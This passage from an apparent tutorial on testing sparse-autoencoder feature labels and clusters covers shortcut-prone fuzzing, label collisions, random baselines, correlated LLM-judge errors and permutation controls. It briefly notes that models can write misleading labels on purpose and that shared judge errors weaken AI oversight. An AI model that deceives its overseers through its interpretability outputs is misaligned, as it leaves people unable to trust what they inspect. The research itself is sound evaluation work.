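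Even the tests that should catch bad labels share a step, which is building the test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small. The activating snippets are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the most strongly active token is the middle one. The marks in the non-activating snippets almost never include the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 random features, while the language model judges scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but the rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in the non-activating snippets were placed randomly.

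The judges rarely followed this shortcut when it gave the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such snippets per judge. A good fuzzing score on these items is still weak evidence for a label, because a judge could get one with any label by following the shortcut. Chen also tested one judge on simulation, using windows of natural text cut at random points. The judge scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels clearly mattered in that test.

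Errors can also pass from old labels to new ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers and has GPT-4.1-mini rate how similar new labels are to them. A correct label for the feature that responds to the programming language Dart would get a poor rating, because Neuronpedia's label for that feature is about web development.

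Several different faults can produce the same empty agreement, and they need different tests:

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are wrong in the same way | Features for dates and for money both have labels about law | Detection on text from another source |
| Labels are too general to separate features | "Plural nouns" on dozens of features | Texts that activate a similar feature |
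| The judge shares the explainer's habits | Both take "under someone's belt" to be about clothing | A human judge, or a test without labels |

### One label for many features

The shared label in a descriptive collision may be accurate for every feature that carries it, so checking labels one at a time won't reveal the problem. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measures it by how much a label reveals about which feature it came from. With $N$ features, of which $n_a$ carry label $a$, the mutual information between feature $F$ and label $A$ is

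$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to single out one feature, and the sum is the number still needed once the label is known. Eight features, for example, need 3 bits. If four of them share a label, two share another and the last two each have their own, the sum is $\frac{4}{8}\cdot 2 + \frac{2}{8}\cdot 1 = 1.25$ bits. The labels therefore supply 1.75 of the 3 bits.

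McCann applied the formula to 722 labelled features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, which shared 235 distinct labels. Singling out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The most common label, "plural nouns", was on 101 features across 18 combinations of layer and model component, and it accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

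Each label covered about three features on average, but group sizes were very uneven, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. McCann's counts for the 15 most common labels are enough to show that the average feature belonged to a group of at least 20 with the same label.

These figures don't generalize to a typical dictionary, because the features aren't a random sample. They come from a project on sparse feature circuits, which looked for features involved in particular tasks, and all 15 of the most common labels concern grammatical number, gender or pronouns. Some of the repetition may also be real, because a model can represent plural nouns in many layers, and McCann accepts that such collisions may be benign. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 470 features for one model and 277 for the other make 747, and the single duplicate it mentions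 doesn't explain the drop to 722.

People wrote these labels, too. McCann argues that collisions should be at least as severe with model-written labels, because explainers see fewer examples and use a narrower vocabulary, but did not measure this. McCann counts only identical labels as collisions, so model-written labels could even collide less often. Explainers often write long labels, which rarely match word for word even when they mean the same thing, as with the near-paraphrases for the "north" features in GPT-2 Small. The definition already misses some collisions among the human-written labels, where "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. Measuring collisions among model-written labels would first require grouping the paraphrases, and the result would depend on how strict that grouping is.

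Screening out vague wording only partly helps. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, instructs its judge to be cautious with labels such as "things", "terms" or "important words". The label "plural nouns" would easily pass this filter, because the phrase is not vague and is too general only in that so many features fit it.

### What collision does to a coherence score

Any group of features that are all labelled "plural nouns" gets the best possible score from a label-based measure, because the label embeddings are identical, purity is 1, and a judge who reads the labels sees a perfect theme. An algorithm that clusters by label would put all 101 features with this label together, and the cluster would appear extremely coherent.

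The annotators' notes suggest these features are less uniform. Some are active in algebra, others in scientific text or code, and some predict verb forms such as "are" and "were". A feature that detects a plural noun and one that prepares a plural verb do different things, so merging them into one supernode would hide a step in the circuit.

Detection scores don't reveal this. McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. The proof is correct but covers the least troubling case, because no label written from those texts could separate the two features. Features that are active on only some of the same texts matter more. The label "plural nouns" can predict well when each feature is active, as tested against random text, without capturing how the features differ.

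McCann's main remedy is discrimination scoring, which tests a label on texts that activate a similar feature. For a feature $f$ with label $\ell_f$, it takes the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts as $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, it draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge estimates the probability $J(t, \ell_f)$ that $f$ is active on each text, using only the label. The score is

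$$S_{disc}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+, \ell_f) > J(t^-, \ell_f)\right]$$

Suppose $f$ responds to plural nouns in algebra and $g$ to plural nouns in news reports. With the label "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text, so the score is about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. Ties should count as half, as they do in the clarity score in *FADE*. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. The paper proposes the method but does not test it.

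For clusters, it makes sense to compute the score twice, once with neighbours from the same cluster and once with neighbours from outside it. If four near-copies of a feature for "north" share a label, the label will score about 0.5 within the cluster, which is not a problem. It should score much higher against features for other directions. If it scores about 0.5 against those too, the label is too general, and the fact that it repeats across the cluster is not evidence of coherence.

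McCann also suggests a correction that needs no new judgments: dividing each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would be a mistake for clusters. The four "north" features might each have a detection score of 0.95, which the correction would cut to 0.24, while four unrelated features with four different labels would keep their full scores. A useless label would score 0.5 if only one feature had it, which is higher than the 0.475 an accurate label would get if two features shared it. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label.

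### Good label scores from an untrained network

Labels can also be accurate and agree with each other without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

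- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- a version with new random weights throughout, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control in which each token gets a new random vector every time it appears

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features per SAE and then judged the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

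The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar vectors, so an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to label. The control removes this regularity, and the scores collapse. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. They used the same entropy formula as for the categories in a cluster, applied to the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token.

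In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random versions, it was usually lower and did not rise comparably. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well.

Some of the printed labels are also far too general. One feature in a random version was active on the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The feature is simple, but a label-based measure would place it near almost any other feature. Another feature, active on the word "small", had a reasonable label about adjectives of size.

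Good labels can make a cluster look coherent when the network has no such cluster. Suppose a network with random embeddings and weights has features for "small", "large" and "huge". Their labels and activating texts would all be about size, so the cluster would do well on a label-based measure and on an intruder test with texts, although almost nothing in the network connects the three words. The explainer and the judge connect them through their meanings in English. Decoder cosine would be the better guide here, because the three decoder vectors would probably be nearly at right angles.

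Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores may fail to show when SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones. They tested a single family of models and mainly one explainer. They also note that a random network arguably performs a simple computation, since it preserves structure in its input, and that an SAE may describe that computation correctly.

### SAEs with random parts

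In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first fixes the decoder vectors at random values. The second lets them change during training but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. The third fixes the encoder vectors at random values, which largely determine when each feature is active.

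GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then used each label to tell 50 activating texts from 50 non-activating ones. For one SAE design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version with restricted decoder vectors. This seems to show that labels are about as good for random features as for trained ones.

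But this baseline is only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. That is a strong match, since two random vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also fully trainable, and it largely determines which texts activate a feature and therefore the feature's label. The baseline with a random encoder is a better test of labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

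The result is therefore more worrying for decoder vectors than for labels. A dictionary can have accurate labels even if training has barely moved its decoder vectors from random values. The random part of each vector also makes features look less similar. If two vectors shared the same learned direction and each had a cosine of 0.6 with it, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.36. High label fidelity doesn't guarantee that distances between decoder vectors are meaningful, so clusters formed from those distances need their own check.

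A simulation with known features supports the same caution. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies as uneven as in real models. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Unlike real features, the simulated ones were active independently of each other. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

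### Judges that share the explainer's habits

In the study of random networks, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the labels. GPT-4o-mini did both in the sanity checks, and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash for both in most conditions. Using one model is simpler, but the judge may accept a wrong label because it would have written the same one.

Studies of other tasks suggest this risk is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade each other's answers. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the judged model's similarity to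 the judge, and the two remained related after controlling for the judged model's accuracy.

Using a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judges on datasets of preferences between answers, three leading models from different providers were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

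$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two judges each have an error rate of $p = 0.08$ and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors raises this to about 4.8%, more than seven times as much and close to the factor of 7.7 that the paper reports. When one judge is wrong, the other is then wrong about 60% of the time instead of 8%, so the second judge catches fewer than half of the first judge's errors. Agreement among several explainers has the same weakness.

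Even a different kind of judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper could not determine why, but possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the task.

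None of these four papers tested feature labels, so the size of the effect for them is unknown. It could be smaller in a detection test, where the judge has to predict measured activity and a shared mistake about the feature will often produce wrong predictions. It is likely to be larger when a judge only reads labels and rates how well they fit together, because nothing in that task can reveal a shared mistake. Models can also produce misleading labels on purpose, which would make agreement between labels from one model even weaker evidence that they are correct.

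### Groups that a model forms by reading labels

The problem is most direct when a language model forms the groups from the labels. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label the features in an attribution graph and then sort the labels into supernodes. The 50 most influential features defined the first groups, the rest joined in batches, and a final pass merged or removed groups. To compare the results with groupings made by people on 15 graphs, the researchers had a model write a description of each supernode from its members' labels. Using this description, a judge had to pick the one label out of ten that belonged to a member and, in a separate test, the five texts out of ten that activated members.

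| Grouping | Finds the member's label (chance 10%) | Finds the members' texts (chance 50%) | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The second row is the fairest comparison with people because the groups are similar in size. GPT-5 mini's groups lead by 14 percentage points when the judge reads labels, but the lead disappears when the judge reads texts. This is expected if sorting by labels makes the labels in a group more alike without making the features more alike. If every label in a group were wrong in the same way, the group would still score high when the judge reads labels, but its score would probably fall towards chance when the judge reads texts.

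The first test is also too easy for any grouping, because the description is based on the members' labels, including the one the judge later has to find. This probably explains why even random groups score more than twice the chance level. Writing the description without that label would fix the problem.

Outsiders come from the features that a grouping left out, and this may add to the full version's lead. People grouped about 34 of the roughly 585 features per graph, so many of the features they left out may fit one of their groups. GPT-5 mini grouped about 208, and most of the rest were features it had found irrelevant or hard to place. The judge therefore has an easier task with GPT-5 mini's groups.

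Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The order of the groupings on the label test stayed the same, and they concluded that judge bias was not a significant problem. That conclusion is reasonable for the judging step. But the new judges read the same labels, including any errors in them, so the check doesn't cover the earlier steps that produced the labels.

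The activating texts provide better support for these groups. Scores of 82% to 83%, compared with 55% for random groups, are good evidence that the supernodes correspond to something in those texts. The paper also has causal evidence from 100 questions about capitals, such as the one about Dallas. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. This could partly reflect GPT-5 mini's knowledge, since it saw the question and Gemma-2-2B's most likely answers while forming the groups. But switching the supernode off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. GPT-5 mini's knowledge can't explain that result, because the effect occurred inside Gemma-2-2B.

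## Controls and a complete worked test

A test such as switching off a supernode is informative only if it could have failed. If random features or shuffled labels would have done just as well, a high score is not evidence of coherence. A control checks this by repeating the test with one thing randomised and the rest unchanged. The full procedure has nine steps, and each blocks a way for an incoherent cluster to pass:

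| Step | False pass that it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | Someone tries several measures and keeps the one that came out well |
| 2. Fix the clusters | Someone removes the misfits after seeing the scores |
| 3. Choose a measure that does not reuse the clustering signal | The score is high because the algorithm aimed for it |
| 4. Draw null clusters matched in size and activation frequency | Random features would score as well |
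| 5. Shuffle the labels | The judge gives good scores whatever the labels say |
| 6. Relabel with a different model | The labels agree because one explainer wrote them all |
| 7. Blind the judge | The judge recognises real clusters by their name or format |
| 8. Have people check a sample | All the models make the same mistake |
| 9. Report all clusters | A few lucky clusters stand in for the rest |

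A control tests only the factor it randomises. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares matched features from SAEs trained with different random seeds by their effect on the output. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 pairs passed after the matches were shuffled. The result therefore depends on the matching, but the paper points out that this control can't show whether it also depends on the training of the decoder vectors. Testing that requires another baseline, such as a network with random weights.

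### Using the same data twice

Computing a silhouette from the same similarities that produced the clusters is what statisticians call "double dipping". Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) points out that they can find a significant difference between two clusters even if all the points come from a single bell curve.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, report that false positives remain far too common even when one data set defines the groups and another tests them, because the new points are normally assigned to groups using the same values that the test then compares. They derived corrected p-values for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, did so for k-means. These corrections apply to differences between averages, so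 they don't carry over directly to a judge's ratings or to intruder accuracy. Those measures still need evidence that the clustering algorithm did not see, such as the texts that activate the features when the clusters were built from decoder vectors.

### Random partitions and arbitrary collections

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) clustered solutions to mathematics problems instead of features, but its controls would work for features too. Eight open-weight models each solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers measured how active the parts of the model were during each solution and how strongly the model's predictions depended on them. They then used k-means to group the solutions separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source, producing 225 clusters in total. They claimed that the clusters follow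 the solution method, such as translating constraints into equations and eliminating variables, more than the topic.

Their test of structure compared the silhouette of each clustering with those of 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes. If $b$ of $B$ random partitions score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

In all 40 cases $b$ was 0, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1. If the real partition were random like the others, it would be equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/201. The simpler formula $b/B$ would give a p-value of zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect, and no correction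 for multiple tests could remove them. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added 1 is exact under suitable conditions, including that all the permutations are effectively different from each other and from the original.

The p-values are correct, but random partitions are too easy to beat. K-means produces compact clusters, and Goudarzi and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. The random partitions had neither advantage, so k-means would probably have beaten them even on data without clusters. When the researchers clustered the written solutions by their wording instead, those clusters also passed in all 40 cases, although they matched the topics much more closely. More than 70% of the solutions came from one topic in 82% of the text clusters, compared with 37% of the activity clusters. A stricter control would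 run the whole clustering procedure on data whose structure has been removed, for instance by shuffling each column of measurements separately.

The test of meaning is more convincing. Two judges read five solutions from each cluster and named the shared approach. A cluster counted as coherent only if at least four of the five followed that approach and the name was more specific than the topic or cut across topics. The prompt rejected generic names such as "algebraic manipulation". The judges also read 80 arbitrary collections, each made up of five random solutions from other clusters in the same source:

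| Judge | Real clusters judged coherent | Arbitrary collections judged coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 11.2% |

Goudarzi and colleagues set their pass marks in advance: at least 60% for real clusters, at most 20% for the collections, and a gap of at least 40 points. The low rates for the collections show that these judges don't approve everything, which can't be assumed.

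The comparison still favours the real clusters, because their five solutions were those closest to the centre, while the collections contained random solutions. In the book-review experiment described earlier, replacing central sentences with random ones lowered intruder accuracy by 17 to 22 points. An effect of that size wouldn't explain a gap of 66 to 76 points, but the rate for typical cluster members is probably lower than 80%. Drawing solutions at random from the real clusters too would make the comparison fairer. No humans checked the judges' verdicts, which Goudarzi and colleagues list as a limitation.

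They also asked the models to solve the same problem by different methods. Depending on the model, the solutions landed in at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of problems. As a control, they reworded the problems, and in seven of the eight models 70% to 84% of the reworded versions stayed in the original cluster. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because a problem with three requested methods has three chances to produce a change. The control should have used the same scoring rule as the test of different methods. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of rewordings stayed in the original cluster. If each rewording changed cluster independently, three of them would land in at least two clusters about 62% of the time, close to the 64% that the paper reports for different methods. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives about 45%, well below the reported 94%.

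### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether labelled supernodes do what their names suggest. They used Gemma-2-2B and features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and common in attribution graphs. For a question about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital, which changed the model's answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

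They compared the supernodes with two controls. One used random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer. The other took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the supernodes. The table shows how often the new answer appeared:

| Questions | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
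|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes clearly did better on the first three sets of questions. For painters, the comparison with the most influential features covered only 56 pairs and was not significant ($p = 0.23$).

Each success rate counts the best of several attempts, so the controls need several attempts too. The supernodes had seven, one for each combination of supernode types, and the random features had three. Both also had a search for the best strength. If attempts succeed independently, seven attempts would raise the random features' 7.6% on company founders to about 17%, still well below the supernodes' 41.7%. The random figure for state capitals is also doubtful because it is lower than the 4.6% the paper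 gives for single random sets without the strength search, and the best of three can't be lower than that under the same scoring rule. Both figures are far below the supernodes' 72.8%.

The outcome measured matters as much as the control. Random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the supernodes did in three of the four sets. Almost any large intervention disrupts an answer, so losing the correct answer after switching off a cluster is weak evidence unless a matched random set fails to have the same effect. A particular new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to appear by accident.

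In a smaller experiment, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect questions about the other 49 states to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with supernodes from a person's annotation of the Dallas graph. When they shuffled the labels on the 22 features in that annotation, they succeeded for none, so the labels carried information about what the features do. However, the automatic supernodes amplified about 97 features at a time, while the human ones amplified only 4. Many of the 97 may have contributed little, so a supernode can pass a swap test even if some of its members don't belong.

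An early control in this experiment was supposed to exclude the pipeline's labels. It selected the most influential features, but then mistakenly used the labels to decide which of them to amplify. With 21, 100 and 200 features, it redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. Without the labels, it redirected 6%, 12% and 2%. The mistake hid a real effect, though a flawed control can just as easily make an effect appear where there is none.

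### Three explainers, three scores and three experts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for finding out why a label fails. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote a label for every feature. Each label then got a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, so every feature had nine scores. Users sort the features into five categories:

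| Category | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels capture what the activating examples share | None |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
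| Noisy activation | The activating examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

One case of incoherent splitting involved a feature for words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another for "state", which was an arbitrary exception to the first feature. Both features had accurate labels, and an expert found the problem only by comparing their examples.

*DECODE* also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings. If explainer $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p_e$, so that long labels don't count for more. A group $C_k$ with phrases from $m_k$ of the $N$ explainers contributes

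$$S_k = \frac{m_k - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}\frac{1}{p_e}$$

where $j$ numbers an explainer's phrases. The consensus score is the sum of the $S_k$ divided by $N$. Suppose two explainers write only "missing items", while the third writes "missing items" and "legal citations". The shared group has a total weight of 2.5 and phrases from all three explainers, so it contributes 2.5. The phrase about citations contributes nothing, and the consensus score is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

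Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases, so they added the nine scores. If all three explainers labeled a hundred different features "plural nouns", each feature would get a perfect consensus score. The nine scores aren't fully independent either, because Llama wrote one of the labels and also judged the fuzzing and detection tests. Kim and colleagues argue that classification tasks leave less room for self-preference than open-ended ratings do.

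Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool and labelled 138 to 168 items by hand. Classifiers then extended their judgments to the remaining features. Across the three sessions, 45% to 51% of features were well-explained and 43% to 46% had noisy activations. The experts disagreed much more about the rarer problems. For example, there were 70 cases of missed syntax in one expert's session and 1,187 in another's.

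To check the results, one of the paper's authors labelled 233 features using suggestions from a language model, so this reference set reflects one informed opinion. Simple rules based on the automatic scores marked 58% of the set's noisy features as well-explained, which means that features without a coherent pattern often scored well. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features. On F1, averaged over the five categories, the automatic rules scored 0.36 and the individual experts 0.37 to 0.41. The labels that experts assigned themselves scored 0.60 to 0.65, but those that the classifiers extended to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. A few hours of human review is therefore useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not enough for a classifier to identify which individual features have it.

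### An invented example

The details and numbers in this example are invented. A researcher clusters the decoder vectors of an SAE and gets 50 clusters of 12 features each. An explainer has labelled the features using a collection of web pages. In one cluster, all 12 labels are about food, and a judge who reads them rates the cluster 5 out of 5.

The researcher writes down the claim that all 12 features respond to text about preparing or eating food, and that outside features generally don't. The claim fails if a judge can tell an outside feature's snippet from the members' snippets no more reliably than in random groups. The researcher then saves the membership of all 50 clusters and doesn't change it afterward.

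Because the clusters come from decoder vectors, the researcher runs an intruder test on activating texts. Each question has one snippet from each of four features in a cluster and one from a feature outside it, all taken from a new and more varied text collection. The judge gets 42 of 100 questions right, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

To build a null cluster, the researcher replaces each member with a random outside feature that is active about equally often. This matters because features that are active on nearly every text have snippets with no common theme. If the null clusters contained too many of them, they would be too easy to beat. Each null cluster also gets 100 questions. Of 200 null clusters, 3 score 42% or more:

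$$p = \frac{3 + 1}{200 + 1} = \frac{4}{201} \approx 0.020$$

This would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if the food cluster were the only one tested. But if all 50 clusters were random and the tests independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one passing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/50 = 0.001. With 200 null clusters, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, so no cluster could pass. The researcher needs at least 999, because 1/(999 + 1) is exactly 0.001. She draws 999, and 14 of them score at least 42%. The p-value is 15/1,000, or 0.015, so the food cluster fails.

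At half a cent per question, 999 null clusters for each of 50 real ones would cost about $25,000. Clusters with the same size and similar activation frequencies can share null clusters, which reduces the cost. Another option is the method in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which compares the highest observed score with a distribution of highest scores. The researcher would draw one null cluster for each real one, record the highest score among them, and repeat this 200 times. A real cluster passes at the 0.05 level if no more than 9 of these 200 scores match or exceed its own. This takes 10,000 null clusters instead of 49,950. It works best when the clusters are similar, because otherwise those with the noisiest scores will produce most of the highest scores.

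Next, the researcher checks the labels with a detection test on the original web pages. Accuracy is 78% with the real labels and 51% with labels from random features, so the judge is using the labels. When the researcher shuffles the labels among the 12 members, accuracy falls only to 75%, so the labels describe something common to the group but hardly distinguish its members. Chen proposes that the score must also beat the best rule that doesn't use the label.

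The researcher then has a model from another company write new labels, using examples from the varied collection. Seven labels are still about food, but the other five are now about fractions, commas in lists, units of time, numbered steps and short commands. All five are common in recipes, and the original web pages included many recipe sites. The intruder result fits this, since an ideal judge would score about 42% on a cluster with seven related and five unrelated members.

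Changing the explainer but not the examples might have missed the problem. New examples from the same source are also worth trying. When van der Ben and colleagues labelled one feature from five random draws, the simulation scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.71.

Throughout, the judge sees real and null clusters in random order, in the same format and without names. The researcher also tries rules that guess the intruder from its length or number of marks, and these score close to 20%. Such cues can be strong. Chen trained a small scoring model on Neuronpedia's stored snippets without any labels, and it still reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

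Null clusters also show which verdict a judge gives when there is nothing to find. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a panel of five language models identified the emotion in texts produced by steering. For a random feature, 6 of 7 verdicts were "confusion", because the text was incoherent. Without this control, such verdicts might have been taken as evidence of a confusion feature.

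People then check a sample of the original labels. To estimate an error rate $q$ to within a margin $E$ with 95% confidence, the number of features needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1-q)}{E^2}$$

The error rate isn't known in advance, so the researcher uses $q = 0.5$, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is about 96, and for 5 points it is about 384. The researcher draws the 96 features at random from all 600 clustered features. Taking eight whole clusters, which also contain 96 features, would give a less precise estimate because errors within a cluster tend to be correlated.

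The reviewers find 22 wrong labels, an error rate of 23% with an interval from about 15% to 31%. This rate covers all the clustered features and is a poor guide to any single cluster, so the reviewers also check all 12 members of the food cluster and confirm the five misfits. At the pace of the *DECODE* experts, who took 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's labels were adequate, one person can review the sample in about an hour and a half. Reviewers should read the activating texts before the labels. The one expert who looked at the explainers' consensus first later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring.

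Finally, the researcher reports the scores of all 50 clusters, including the failed food cluster. The seven real food features may still form a good cluster, but that is a new claim and must be tested on new texts. The researcher must also trim each null cluster to its best seven of 12 features, because dropping the worst members improves any group. The new test is the 51st, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/51 and raises the minimum number of null clusters to 1,019.

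### What to check next

When the measures disagree, the pattern usually suggests a cause:

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High label score, chance-level intruder accuracy | The labels share an error or are too general | Relabel with another model and another text source |
| Low label score, high intruder accuracy | The labels are poor, or the members share only a word or format | Use intruders with the same word and format, then relabel |
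| High silhouette, chance-level intruder accuracy | The score reuses the clustering signal | Run the same clustering on data without structure |
| Real and null clusters both score high | The judge accepts anything, or a cue gives the answer away | Try rules that ignore the content |
| Shuffled labels from the whole dictionary score as well as real ones | The judge isn't using the labels | Rebuild the test items without cues |
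| Only shuffling within the cluster makes no difference | Descriptive collision, or near-copies of one feature | Run an intruder test between members |
| High accuracy with random intruders, low with near ones | The algorithm split a larger cluster | Merge it with its neighbour and test on new texts |
| Low p-value, but accuracy only slightly above chance | A few related members among many unrelated ones | Count how often the judge wrongly picks each member |
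| Explainers agree, but people reject the labels | The explainers share a bias | Have more people read the texts before the labels |
| Switching the cluster off removes the answer, but so do random features | General disruption | Try to produce a specific new answer |
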